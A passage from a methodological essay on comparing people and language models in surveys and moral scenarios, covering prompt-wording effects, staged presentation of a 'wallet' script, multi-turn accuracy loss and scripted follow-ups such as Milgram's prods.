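This suggests that people and models may be sensitive to quite different things, but Tjuatja and colleagues took the human pattern from earlier research and didn't test their own pairs on people. Some of the pairs also differ by much more than Rugg's single verb. In one pair, the model says either whether voting is a privilege that "can be limited" or whether it is a fundamental right that nobody should forbid "in any way". A person could sensibly say no to both. The models, which include versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are now very old. More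 recently, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested in English, German and Polish whether models share people's tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests. It concluded that models are poorly suited to simulating survey respondents.

Oh and Demberg's study shows how such effects can spoil a comparison with people. Takemoto had earlier given models the Moral Machine task, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the respondent must choose which group of people survives. He concluded that the models' preferences were largely similar to people's, with some clear differences. Oh and Demberg reproduced the result for Llama 2, one of those models, but when they changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", its preferences often reversed.

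Oh and Demberg also found that Takemoto's scenarios hadn't distributed the characters evenly between the labels. If young people appear more often under "Case 1", a model biased towards that label will appear to favour young people. With balanced scenarios, some models showed no significant preference on several of the dimensions. But when the scenario contained no real dilemma, models answered accurately with every prompt wording tested.

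### Stable scores and unstable answers

Two later studies seem to disagree about how serious the problem is. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the problem comes from bad scoring. The researchers ran seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 prompt templates that differed in instruction phrasing and answer format, and scored the results in two ways.

The usual method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and treats the most probable one as its choice, without having the model write an answer. This can go wrong if the model would have begun with a phrase like "The correct answer is", because the probabilities of the option letters alone may then have little to do with the answer it would have given. The alternative is to let the model answer freely and have another model judge whether the answer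 matches the correct one.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the usual method of scoring answers by fixed rules gave Google's Gemma-2 model an accuracy anywhere from 25% to 90%, depending on the prompt template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 percentage points, compared with half a point when a model judged the answers. Using a judge also made the ranking of the four open models much more stable, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. Since guessing among four options would give about 25%, it is much more likely that the scoring failed than that some templates made the model unable to answer the questions. Fixed rules gave results about as stable as the judge's on a set of mathematics problems with carefully written scoring rules, so using fixed rules is not in itself the problem.

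Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, are less reassuring. They tested models from four families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) on three sets of objective questions and three sets of questions about opinions and values. For each question and each type of change, they calculated

C = (number of variants that got the most common answer) / (number of variants)

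If a model chooses "hand it in" under eight of ten versions of the wallet question, C is 0.8. The average was 0.849 for objective questions and 0.787 for opinion questions. The type of change mattered much more:

| Change to the prompt | Objective questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout and format | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
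| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instructions | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

The figures for option order are strangely low. A model that can answer an objective question correctly should choose the same answer wherever it appears in the list, and small models from the same four families got 83% to 90% of the ARC questions right in Hua and colleagues' tests. Kamal and colleagues say they converted substituted labels back to the original letters and tracked the correct answer when the options moved, but opinion questions have no correct answer to track. If they sometimes compared letters instead of the text of the options, a model that always chose the same opinion would look inconsistent. Other researchers have also found order effects in models, so there is probably one here, but it may be smaller than the table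 suggests.

The two studies can both be right because Hua and colleagues measured how many questions a model gets right in total, whereas Kamal and colleagues measured whether it gives the same answer to the same question. Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right under one template. If it gets five of those wrong and five others right under another template, its score is still 80, even though ten of its answers have changed.

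Hua and colleagues had human annotators check Gemma-2's answers to 50 of the ARC questions under all 12 templates. On 14% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct, even though overall accuracy hardly varied. On GPQA Diamond, a harder set of science questions, the figure was 48%.

The effects of a wording change can partly cancel out across the many questions in a large benchmark, but the wallet script has only one scenario. The script is also closer to Kamal and colleagues' opinion questions than to a science test, since it has no correct answer to keep the model's response stable when the wording changes.

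Neither study shows what happens when a tester rewords the question itself, as Rugg did. Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and the answer format but not the content of the task, and Kamal and colleagues likewise paraphrased the instructions. It is also unclear whether either study's results apply to current models. Hua and colleagues' open models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and their newest commercial model dated from April 2025. Kamal and colleagues name only the model families, without versions or sizes.

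### When one word affects people and models alike

People and models sometimes react similarly to a change in wording. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios with a missing word and two words to choose from. In one scenario, Ali turns on a stove with soup on it, so the soup gets warmer, and both people and models generally got this right. When the soup was on the table instead, the correct answer was that it gets colder, and both did much worse. People made similar mistakes when they saw a scenario for the second time, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation.

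Changing "stove" to "table" changes the correct answer, so it is a change of meaning rather than a wording effect. Comparing questions about distant places with questions about nearby objects comes closer to testing wording alone. Turning around doesn't change whether something is north of you, whether it is Chicago or a painting. Yet people were right 64% of the time about distant places and 58% about nearby objects, and a small model, gemma-4-12b, also did better with distant places.

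That model's pattern of errors was the closest to people's, with a correlation of 0.89 across question types, but it was only 61% accurate overall, compared with 71% for people. More capable models, such as DeepSeek-R1 at 90% and GPT-5.2 at 87%, resembled people less. This is partly unavoidable, since a model that makes few mistakes can't share many of people's mistakes. So even if a small model reacts much as people do, the best models may not.

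### Why one fixed wording may not be enough

A simple statistical model separates the ways in which wording can affect a comparison. It treats each answer as a sum:

answer = average + subject + wording + (subject × wording) + error

The subject term is how far a group or a model lies above or below the average across all wordings. The wording term is how far a wording raises or lowers all subjects' answers. The subject-by-wording interaction is a wording's effect on one subject beyond its general effect. The error term is the remaining variation between answers.

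If people and a model both get wording A, the difference between their average answers is

(subject_M − subject_P) + (interaction_MA − interaction_PA) + error

where M stands for the model and P for people. The wording term is the same for both, so it drops out, and that is the real benefit of giving everybody the same words. The interaction stays in.

Suppose that wording A is the original stage 1, and wording B begins "You come across a wallet". These are the percentages who would return it (all invented):

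| | Wording A | Wording B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Model | 75% | 35% | 55% |
| Model minus people | +15 | −15 | 0 |

A researcher who used wording A would report that the model is 15 points more honest than people, while one who used wording B would report the opposite. The model and people both average 55% across the two wordings, so the subject terms are zero. Wording A raises the results of both by 12.5 points, and wording B lowers them by the same amount. The apparent difference in honesty comes entirely from the interaction between subject and wording, which adds 7.5 points to the model's result and subtracts 7.5 from people's under A, and does the reverse under B.

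Collecting more answers under wording A wouldn't reveal this. With 1,000 people and 1,000 sessions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points, so a difference of 15 would look certain. Piloting might not reveal it either, because both wordings could be clear.

Such a reversal is more likely when the real difference is small, because the change in wording has to shift the gap by more than the size of the gap itself. The largest shift in the difference between two countries in Silber and colleagues' study was about 9 points, in the comparison of France with one of the two German samples. A shift of that size could reverse a gap of 5 points but not one of 40. There seems to be no good estimate of how much wording usually shifts the gap between people and current models, so a small gap measured with a single wording is weak evidence.

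The interaction matters less when measuring the effect of a manipulation. If it is the same at both stages of the wallet script, subtracting one stage from the other removes it, just as it removes the 2 points that the system prompt added to every model answer. A researcher can check whether the interaction is the same by running both stages under both wordings.

### One wording or many

A researcher who uses a single wording can pilot it thoroughly and compare the results with earlier studies that used the same words. If the only aim is to rank subjects that react to wording in similar ways, a single wording may be enough, as it was for the countries in Silber and colleagues' study.

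Someone may pick the wording that gives the result they like. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) studied six embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can find other texts with a similar meaning. Benchmarks for these models normally use one prompt per task, but Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tried about 40 for each of 11 tasks. By giving one model its best prompts and the others their worst, they could put any of the six in first place, including the one that normally came last.

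That is an upper limit, as they acknowledge, because a developer can't choose the prompts of competing models. When one model got its best prompts and the others kept their normal ones, the changes were smaller, but one model still rose from fifth place to third. The models were also small, with at most 0.6 billion parameters, and weren't asked what they would do. A researcher who gives people and models the same words has less freedom, but can still try several wordings and publish the one with the most striking gap. In the wallet example, he could choose the sign of the result.

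Choosing the wording on which a model performs best doesn't solve the problem either. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 prompts for each of two benchmarks by how well three small models performed with them, repeating the ranking on five random samples of the test questions. With 200 questions per sample, one model had a different best prompt in every sample of one benchmark. The bad prompts were easy to identify, but the order of the good ones depended largely on chance.

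Mizrahi and colleagues argued in 2024 for using many wordings, after finding significant differences in accuracy between versions of the same prompt. Polo and colleagues proposed a more efficient way to estimate the whole distribution of scores across prompts. Hua and colleagues object that earlier work attributed to the models variation that partly came from the scoring. This is a good reason to fix the scoring before measuring how much the wording matters, but a weak argument against using several wordings for a question that has no correct answer.

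Using many wordings also causes problems. Each extra version may change the meaning a little, and an average over ten versions is of little use if three of them are really different questions. Researchers now often ask a language model to write the versions. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen found that prompts written by models and by people gave broadly similar results in their tests. In a comparison with people, however, models might find sentences that a model wrote easier to process, while people find them slightly odd. It would be sensible to have people write at least some of the versions and check all of them.

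### Random wordings from a fixed set

A researcher can standardise a script without relying on a single wording. Before testing begins, she writes several versions, say ten, and checks that people understand them in the same way. One should use the original wording so that the results can still be compared with earlier ones. She then randomly assigns one version to each person and each model session, in equal numbers for both groups.

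Varying the whole script together is best, because ten complete scripts are much easier to check than a set of interchangeable parts. If stage 1, stage 2 and each follow-up had ten versions, there would be 10,000 combinations, and some would read strangely.

Both groups need the same mix of wordings. Suppose a researcher gives the model only wording A but divides people equally between A and B. In the invented example, the model would score 75% and people 55%. Of this 20-point difference, 12.5 points would come from the effect of wording and 7.5 from the interaction between wording and group, with none from a general difference in honesty.

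A person who answered all ten versions would soon notice that they were variations of the same prompt, so each person should get only one. A model can answer every version in separate sessions, which works just as well as long as each version counts equally. At temperature zero, however, a thousand sessions spread over ten wordings may contain little more than ten different answers, so the number of wordings limits what the researcher can learn.

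The effect on sample size depends on what the researcher wants to know. Suppose that there are K wordings and that n people and n model sessions are divided equally among them. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true gap between people and the model across all reasonable wordings, and let σ_P² and σ_M² be the variances of individual answers under a given wording. The variance of the estimated average gap is then roughly

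τ²/K + (σ_P² + σ_M²)/n

K doesn't appear in the second part, so dividing the sample among ten wordings makes the estimate of the average gap no less precise. The first part shrinks as K grows, but increasing n has no effect on it, much as extra interviews by the same interviewer can't remove that interviewer's influence. If about half of the answers are "yes" and τ is 10 percentage points (an invented value), the typical error in the estimated gap is as follows:

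| Number of wordings | 200 people and 200 sessions | 1,000 people and 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 points | 10.2 points |
| 5 | 6.7 points | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 5.9 points | 3.9 points |
| 20 | 5.5 points | 3.2 points |

Two hundred people spread over ten wordings would give a better estimate than a thousand people who all got the same one. Most of the benefit comes from the first few wordings. If τ were only 1 point, the extra versions would make almost no difference, but a researcher who uses one wording can't find out whether that is the case. (If she cares only about the wordings in her set, and not about others she might have written, the first part of the formula disappears.)

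The design becomes expensive when she wants a precise result for each wording. If she splits 1,000 people and 1,000 sessions evenly over ten wordings, each gap rests on 100 answers per group and has a standard error of about 7 points, compared with 2.2 points if everyone had received the same wording. Reaching 2.2 points for every wording would take 10,000 people and 10,000 sessions. She may be able to afford that many sessions, but probably not that many people.

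With two wordings, the interaction is the change in the gap between people and models from one wording to the other. Its estimate has four times the variance of the estimated average gap, so measuring it equally precisely takes four times as many people and sessions. A large interaction is still easy to detect. The 30-point change in the invented example would be about twice its standard error with only 100 people and 100 sessions, and nearly seven times with 1,000 of each.

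For most comparisons, five to ten wordings seem a reasonable compromise. Hua and colleagues found that 12 templates gave almost the same results on ARC-Challenge as more than 100 did, although that was a test of ability and they did not reword the questions themselves. The researcher should publish the gap between the groups for every wording alongside the average, even though the individual figures will be noisy. If several gaps clearly point in opposite directions, the average describes a difference that appears under only some wordings, and it would be misleading to claim that one group is more honest than the other.

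## Presenting the material in fixed stages

In staged presentation, the tester reveals the material in fixed steps and takes an answer at each step before showing the next. In the wallet script, for example, the subject learns that the owner is rich only after saying what they would do. A person and a model can get the same sentences in the same order and still have quite different material in front of them when they answer stage 2.

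### What staging is for

In stage 1, subjects don't yet know that the owner is rich, so that fact can't influence their answers. Staging also lets the tester measure how much the news changes each subject's answer, which is the "drop" in the invented wallet scores.

In staged presentation, each stage depends on the one before it, so stage 2 makes no sense before stage 1. Item order concerns separate probes, such as a question about tax evasion that a tester could put before or after the wallet scenario. Staged presentation also differs from putting worked examples into a prompt, because the subject, not the tester, writes the earlier answers. In a free conversation, the tester reads each answer before deciding what to say next, whereas stage 2 of a staged script is the same whatever the subject said at stage 1.

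Asking the same person twice also makes the measured change more precise. Let σ be the standard deviation of the answers at each stage and r the correlation between a person's two answers. If n people answer both stages, the variance of the average change is

2σ²(1 − r)/n

Using a separate group of n people for each stage would give the estimated change a variance of 2σ²/n. If the same 100 people respond at both stages, with σ = 3 points and r = 0.6, the standard error of the change is about 0.27 points. Matching this precision with separate groups would take 250 people per group, or 500 in total.

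The drawback is that answering stage 1 may itself affect the answer to stage 2. Someone who has just promised to return the wallet may stick to that in order to look consistent, or may suspect that the tester is asking again because they want a different answer. (Follow-ups like "Are you sure?" have the same problem in a stronger form.)

### Order effects in people

The order of questions can influence even moral philosophers' judgements. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, varied the order in which professional philosophers and two comparison groups judged hypothetical moral scenarios. Order affected all three groups to a similar degree. It also had a substantial effect on which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

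In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) again tested for order effects, using the trolley problem. In one case, somebody diverts a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people onto another track, where it kills one. In another, somebody saves the five by pushing a person in front of the trolley. The order of the cases affected philosophers' judgments as much as those of other academics. Making participants wait and encouraging them to consider variants of the scenario didn't reduce the effect. It was no smaller among people who said they already had a stable opinion, or even among those who claimed expertise on that issue. So telling subjects to think carefully is unlikely to remove order effects from a staged script.

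Schuman and Presser surveyed Americans with two questions about abortion, one about a married woman who wants no more children and one about a likely birth defect. The counts in Smith's *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects* imply that about 61% accepted not wanting more children as a reason for abortion when that question came first, but only 48% did when it followed the question about birth defects.

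Schuman and Presser's explanation was that people who had just approved of abortion for birth defects left such cases out when answering the more general question. Smith points out that support fell by 13 percentage points both among people who had approved and among those who hadn't, who had no such cases to leave out. He suggests that after hearing the earlier question, everyone may instead take the later one to be purely about unwanted children. His objection is reasonable, but it rests on only 99 people who hadn't approved, and the fall among them is barely distinguishable from chance.

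In another of their experiments, people said whether Communist reporters should be free to work in the United States and whether American reporters should be free to work in a Communist country. About 57% would admit the Communist reporters when asked about them first, and 76% when asked about the Americans first. Support for the American reporters was 83% when that question came first and 66% when it came second. (The column headings in Smith's table appear to be swapped, so these figures follow his text.) People presumably felt they should apply the same rule to both countries, so the first question determined which rule came to mind.

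Nearly everyone who would admit Communist reporters would also allow American ones, whichever question came first. Question order affected the answers of people who would keep the Communists out. Smith found that order effects depended on the earlier answer in this way in eight of the ten cases he could check. This complicates comparisons between people and models, because if the two groups answer differently at stage 1, having answered will probably affect their stage 2 answers differently too.

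Question order affects answers to factual questions too. Kalton and Schuman describe a crime survey in which a random half of the sample answered a long series of questions about neighbourhood safety and the police before being asked whether they had been victims of crime. That half reported about 20% more personal crimes and 13% more property crimes than the other half, perhaps because the extra questions helped them remember.

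Most pairs of questions don't affect each other, though. *Context Effects in the General Social Survey* (Smith, 1988) describes how Schuman and Presser looked at 113 attitude questions whose context happened to vary in a Detroit survey. Eight showed a significant difference, but chance alone would produce about six, and only three of the eight looked real. Smith also searched several hundred questions and found 11 or 12 that order had probably affected. In one case, people were less trusting of others after answering questions about crime control.

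This is less reassuring for a staged script than for an ordinary questionnaire. The two stages of the wallet script are about the same event, and one immediately follows the other. Kalton and Schuman report that the abortion effect seemed to disappear when unrelated questions came in between, although Smith cites other effects that persisted despite such a gap. A tester could separate the stages in the same way, but the subject might then forget the wallet.

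### Three ways to deliver the wallet script to a model

A tester can put both stages in one message and ask the model to answer them in turn. The model then has the news about the owner in its context before it answers stage 1. This resembles a paper questionnaire with both questions on the same page, except that a person might not read ahead, whereas the model always processes the whole message first. Telling the model to answer the first question without considering the second doesn't remove the second from its context. Presenting the stages this way defeats the first purpose of staging. It still shows a difference between the two answers, but the model already has the stage 2 information when it gives the first one.

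The tester can instead send stage 1, wait for the answer, and then send stage 2 in the same conversation. This is the closest equivalent to an interview or to a web survey that shows one question at a time. When the model answers stage 2, its context contains stage 1 and the exact text of its earlier answer. A person remembers roughly what they said but may have forgotten the exact wording or a condition they attached. If subjects tend to stay consistent with their earlier answers, that tendency may well be stronger in a subject that has the full text.

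Testers can narrow this difference in two ways. A web page can display the person's stage 1 answer above stage 2, or the tester's software can replace the model's answer with a neutral word before sending stage 2. Displaying the answer seems better for comparing the groups, because each subject then has its own real answer in view. But it may make people more consistent, so their results won't be strictly comparable with those of earlier studies that hid the answer.

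The last option is to use a new conversation for each stage. Stage 2 would make no sense on its own, so the tester has to restate everything: "You find a wallet with 200 pounds in an empty street. The owner is rich. What do you do?" The model then has no earlier answer to be consistent with. People can't be made to forget stage 1, so the equivalent for them is to give the short version to one group and the full version to another.

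Comparing the results of the staged conversation with those of the full version in a new session separates two effects:

stage 2 − stage 1 = (full version − stage 1) + (stage 2 − full version)

The first bracket is the effect of the news on subjects who haven't answered before. The second is the effect of having already answered stage 1. Suppose that people and model A from the earlier invented example both average 4 when they get the full version in a new session:

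| | Stage 1 | Stage 2, same session | Full version, new session | Effect of the news | Effect of having answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7 | 5 | 4 | −3 | +1 |
| Model A | 9 | 7 | 4 | −5 | +3 |

The news affects the model much more than it affects people, but the staged version hides this because the model sticks to its first answer. Both groups drop by 2 points in that version, so a researcher who used it alone would conclude that the news affects them equally. The measured effect of sticking to the first answer also includes any effect of reading the facts in two messages rather than one, and there is good evidence that this changes models' answers.

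### What happens when a task arrives in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions from existing tests of programming, database queries, software commands, arithmetic, captioning and summarising. They split each into pieces that together contained the same information. A language model proposed the splits, and the researchers checked and edited them.

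In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. When the problem is split across several messages, the first is a question about how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages mention his sister, his hourly rate, the target of 60 and the melting, one at a time, and the tested model replies after each message.

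A lower score on the split version could mean that the rewritten pieces were less clear than the original. To check this, Laban and colleagues put all the pieces into a single message as a bulleted list. Across 15 models, scores on this list averaged 95.1% of those on the original instruction. When the pieces arrived one at a time, scores were on average 39% lower than on the original, so rewording evidently explains only a small part of the loss. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 91.7 to 70.7 on arithmetic and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries.

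The control isn't perfect, because another model played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rephrasing it to suit the conversation, and the bulleted list didn't include that rephrasing. But when the researchers read several hundred conversations, they found errors by the simulated user or the scoring software in fewer than 5%. The model also had an advantage in the split version, because it could make several attempts and the conversation ended as soon as it got the right answer.

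Two further conditions help to explain the loss. In the first, the simulated user ended with a message that repeated every piece, so the model had just received everything in the bulleted list. GPT-4o scored 76.6 on four of the tasks, compared with 59.1 without the reminder and 90.9 when it got only the list. The model had all the information, so something earlier in the conversation must have lowered its score. In the second condition, every message repeated all the pieces so far, and GPT-4o scored 65.3.

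Laban and colleagues found that models tended to propose a full solution too early, guess the missing details and then rely too heavily on those guesses. Two stages were enough to cause the problem in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the two models they tested with different numbers of stages.

Staging also made the results less predictable. The gap between a model's 90th and 10th percentile scores on the same instruction more than doubled on average, to about 50 points. Lowering the temperature to zero nearly eliminated this variation for GPT-4o when it got the whole instruction at once, but left a gap of about 30 points when the instruction came in pieces. A single run of a staged script at temperature zero may therefore show only one of several quite different conversations that the script can produce.

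The 39% doesn't carry over directly to the wallet script. The first message alone isn't enough to work out when Jay will have 60 snowballs, so any early answer is a guess. Stage 1 of the wallet script is a complete question, and later stages don't make an honest answer to it wrong. The script also has no right answer from which to calculate a loss. The tendency to hold on to an earlier answer may well carry over, though. Laban and colleagues tested only models, so their study can't show whether people given the same pieces would do better.

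### Tests on newer models

Laban's team has since tested models from GPT-5 onwards on the six tasks. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss fell just from 39% to 33%, although some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar loss on questions that require several facts to be combined, and letting the models search for documents didn't remove it.

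*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on the same kind of split tasks. The size of the loss depended on both the model and the task, and models that did better with the complete instruction didn't necessarily lose less when it was split.

They then tested how much the models' own earlier answers contributed. They took finished conversations, left the user's messages unchanged, and replaced every model answer except the last with the word "Acknowledged". The same model then wrote a new final answer. Across 2,973 conversations, this raised the average score by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set of 264 conversations, the average rose by 0.069. It rose by almost the same amount, 0.068, when they repeated the word until it was as long as the original answer, so the benefit didn't come simply from a shorter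 context.

Li and colleagues also replaced one answer at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, but most replacements changed nothing. Because the researchers had picked conversations with poor results, some would probably have improved on a second run anyway.

The average effect of 0.027 is small, which should reassure anyone who expected a model's earlier answers to dominate its later ones. But these tasks have right answers, which make the model likely to respond the same way whatever it said before. The wallet question has no right answer, and I know of no reason to assume the effect would stay as small there. Researchers can easily test this by sending stage 1 and stage 2 of the wallet script with the word "Acknowledged" in place of the model's first answer, then comparing the results with those of the ordinary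 staged conversation. Both versions split the text, so the difference between them measures the effect of having the earlier answer in view.

Studies of longer dialogues are harder to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones, while GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. This roughly halved the gap between them. However, the later questions differed from the first and may have been harder, so the fall can't be attributed to the conversation alone.

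### Matching what people see on a page

Which items are shown together can matter as much as the order they are shown in. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (Nguyen and Rosseel, 2025) studied how people and 12 models judge the writers of tweets with unusual spellings, such as "See you 2morrow". The 217 human participants saw each tweet next to the same tweet in standard spelling. They rated how formal each one was and how careful its writer seemed, and guessed the writer's age.

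The models rated the tweets under two conditions, with either a single tweet or both versions in each prompt. Human participants also saw both versions on one page. The order of the versions in the paired prompts was balanced. All 12 models agreed more closely with people when the prompt contained both versions. For GPT-5, the correlation with people's average ratings rose from 0.654 to 0.845.

That correlation is easy to inflate. Nguyen and Rosseel tried a dummy model that gave every standard spelling 99 or 100 and every unusual one 0 or 1, and it scored 0.717. A stricter measure tests whether a model and people agree on how much each spelling changes the impression. On this measure, the dummy scored about zero, while GPT-5 scored 0.166 with single tweets and 0.524 with pairs. A researcher who had given the models one tweet at a time would have concluded that GPT-5's ratings barely reflected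 which spellings matter most to people.

The effects still differed in size when people and models saw the same page. When both rated pairs of tweets, swapping two letters in a word lowered people's ratings of the writer's carefulness by 50 points on average and GPT-5's by 72. The study also had no group of people who saw single tweets. People's ratings might have shifted as much as the models' did, in which case people's and models' ratings of single tweets could also have agreed reasonably well. Each person rated 21 pairs in one sitting and could still compare a tweet with those on earlier pages, while each prompt gave the model only one pair.

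The model should receive the wallet script in the same steps as people do. If people see both stages on one page, the model should get them in one message. If people see stage 2 only after submitting an answer, the model should get it as a second message in the same conversation.

### What the script must fix

The script must state which sentences belong to each stage and what counts as an answer that ends it. At stage 1, a model may write that it would return the wallet unless the owner turned out to be rich, which partly answers stage 2. It may also ask a question instead of answering. The simplest rule for both people and models is to record the response and show stage 2 regardless. If a web page requires a usable answer before a person can continue, the model's software should also repeat the question after an unusable answer.

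People should not have a back button, because it would let them change their stage 1 answer after learning that the owner is rich. A model can't edit an answer it has sent, but at stage 2 it can write that its first answer was wrong. The stage 1 score should still come from the original answer for both people and models. If the tester warns people that more information will follow and that they can't go back, the model needs the same warning, because the warning may make first answers more cautious.

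The script should specify whether the stage 1 text and the subject's answer stay on the screen for human participants, and whether the software resends both to the model. Researchers should check this at every stage of a long script, because some harnesses shorten or summarise old messages to save space. A model might then receive its exact answer at stage 2 but only a summary of it at stage 10.

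**New sessions.** Each run of the script should begin in a new conversation with the model. This is harder to match when people complete several scripts in one sitting, because they remember the wallet dilemma when they reach the next one. Either each person should get only one script, which takes more people, or the model should get all the scripts in one conversation, with the order randomised for both groups. A script borrowed from an earlier study of people raises a similar problem. Kalton and Schuman observe that repeating a question from another survey is fairly easy but repeating its whole questionnaire is extremely difficult, and the answers to the borrowed question may depend on what came before it.

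## Fixed follow-up sequences

The wallet script has two follow-ups, "Why?" and "Are you sure?", but so far no rules for using them. One tester might ask "Are you sure?" only when an answer sounds dishonest, while another might ask everybody. In a fixed follow-up sequence, the researcher decides the wording, order and conditions of use before testing begins, so that two testers who hear the same answer will say the same thing next.

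Besides asking "Why?", a tester can follow an answer with a clarification or a hint. A clarification explains the question, as the interviewers in Conrad and Schober's experiments were free to do. A hint, such as "Think how the owner must feel", leads the subject towards a particular answer. A researcher can script both, but unlike "Why?", they give the subject new information. In an adaptive interview, the interviewer makes up each question after hearing the last answer, so every subject may get different questions.

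### How instruments script their follow-ups

When a follow-up is used matters as much as how it is worded. If a sympathetic Wechsler examiner says "Tell me more about it" after clear but poor answers as well as unclear ones, the test-taker gets a second chance that people in the norm group didn't have.

Follow-ups in surveys are supposed to be neutral. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) tested follow-ups that suggested an answer. A chatbot asked people open questions, such as where they got their news. For some of the 1,800 participants, it then assigned the answer to a category and asked whether that was correct. When it proposed a category of news source, people said yes 93% of the time, but human coders who read the same kind of answers agreed with only 61% of its choices. People may know better than a coder what they meant. But many were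 probably just being agreeable, because they chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while coders thought it applied to between 10% and 40% of answers. This supports Fowler and Mangione's ban on follow-ups that invite a yes or no.

In the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule, an examiner uses graded prompts while observing how somebody behaves in set social situations. To test whether a young child follows another person's attention, the examiner first looks towards an object, and points to it only if the child doesn't respond. The score depends on which prompt the child responded to.

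### Milgram's four prods

The best-known follow-up sequence in psychology comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. As Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, describes, 40 men thought that they were helping with a study of memory. An experimenter told each of them to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time, from 15 to 450 volts. The other man was an accomplice and the shocks weren't real. If a participant was unwilling to go on, the experimenter used these prods:

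1. "Please continue" or "Please go on."
2. "The experiment requires that you continue."
3. "It is absolutely essential that you continue."
4. "You have no other choice, you must go on."

The experimenter could use each prod only after the one before it had failed. If the participant still refused after the fourth, the session ended. If he gave in and later objected again, the experimenter restarted the sequence from the first prod. The experimenter also had two special prods for particular objections. If the participant asked about permanent injury, for instance, the experimenter said there would be no lasting tissue damage and then used prods 2 to 4 if necessary.

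These rules are clear, but they don't give everyone the same treatment. A man who hesitates at ten different switches and gives in each time hears "Please continue" ten times and may never hear the other prods, while a man who flatly refuses at 150 volts hears all four within a minute. Milgram's score is the highest shock given, so someone who reached 450 volts without any prompting gets the same score as someone who argued all the way. The pressure on each of the 26 men who went to the end depended on how much he had objected.

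### What the recordings show

Later researchers have used Milgram's tape recordings to check what the experimenter actually said. Gibson (2013), in *'The last possible resort'*, found a tactic that seems to be missing from all of Milgram's published accounts. In a version of the experiment where participants heard the victim's recorded protests, one man refused to continue beyond 120 volts without the victim's consent. John Williams, who played the experimenter, apparently left the room briefly, came back and reported that the victim seemed willing to go on.

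Later that evening, Milgram and Williams agreed that Williams would use this tactic only if the ordinary commands had failed and the participant specifically asked him to check on the victim. He used it twice more within about a week, both times before reaching the fourth prod and without a clear request. In a later version with female participants, one woman repeatedly asked him to check. He told her that he could contact the victim only through the microphone, and he eventually ended the session.

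So the same request led to a visit in one condition and a refusal in another. Anyone who compares the two conditions to see whether women obey more than men is also comparing two follow-up procedures. (The victim's supposed heart complaint, which Milgram added in between, is another difference.)

The visits had little effect on the published result. All three men who received a visit still refused to continue later on. The average highest shock in that condition was at switch 24.53 out of 30, and Gibson calculates that it would have been 24.25 if the three had stopped when Williams left the room. But this calculation covers only one tactic, and nobody can calculate the effects of the many smaller departures in the recordings this way.

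Such departures matter more when conditions are small. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry's *Meta-Milgram* combined 21 conditions with 740 participants, or about 35 each, and found that 43.6% went to the maximum. In a condition of 35 people, raising the rate by almost 9 percentage points would take only three people whom extra pressure moved from refusal to full obedience. *Meta-Milgram* coded each condition by features such as the relation between experimenter and participant, to find which ones predicted obedience. It acknowledges that this coding could not capture how often the experimenter went beyond the four prods. If he pushed harder in some conditions than in others, part of the apparent effect of the situation is due to that extra pressure.

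The Open University's *‘Please continue’* describes psychologist David Kaposi's study of 140 recorded sessions. The experimenter said "Please continue" far more often than the other three prods combined, and participants almost always went on. When the experimenter made unscripted arguments, participants tended to leave at once. Kaposi concludes that the polite phrase was the most powerful part of the procedure.

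The comparison doesn't justify that conclusion, because everyone who showed any reluctance heard "Please continue", including people who would have carried on anyway, whereas only people who had already resisted that prod were supposed to hear the stronger ones. The first prod would therefore have had the best record even if all four were equally persuasive. A report in The Psychologist on a study by Hollander shows how different the two groups were. Of the participants who eventually defied the experimenter, 98% had tried to stop at least once, compared with 19% of those who went to the end. To find out which prod was strongest, researchers would have to randomly assign different prods to people who had objected in the same way.

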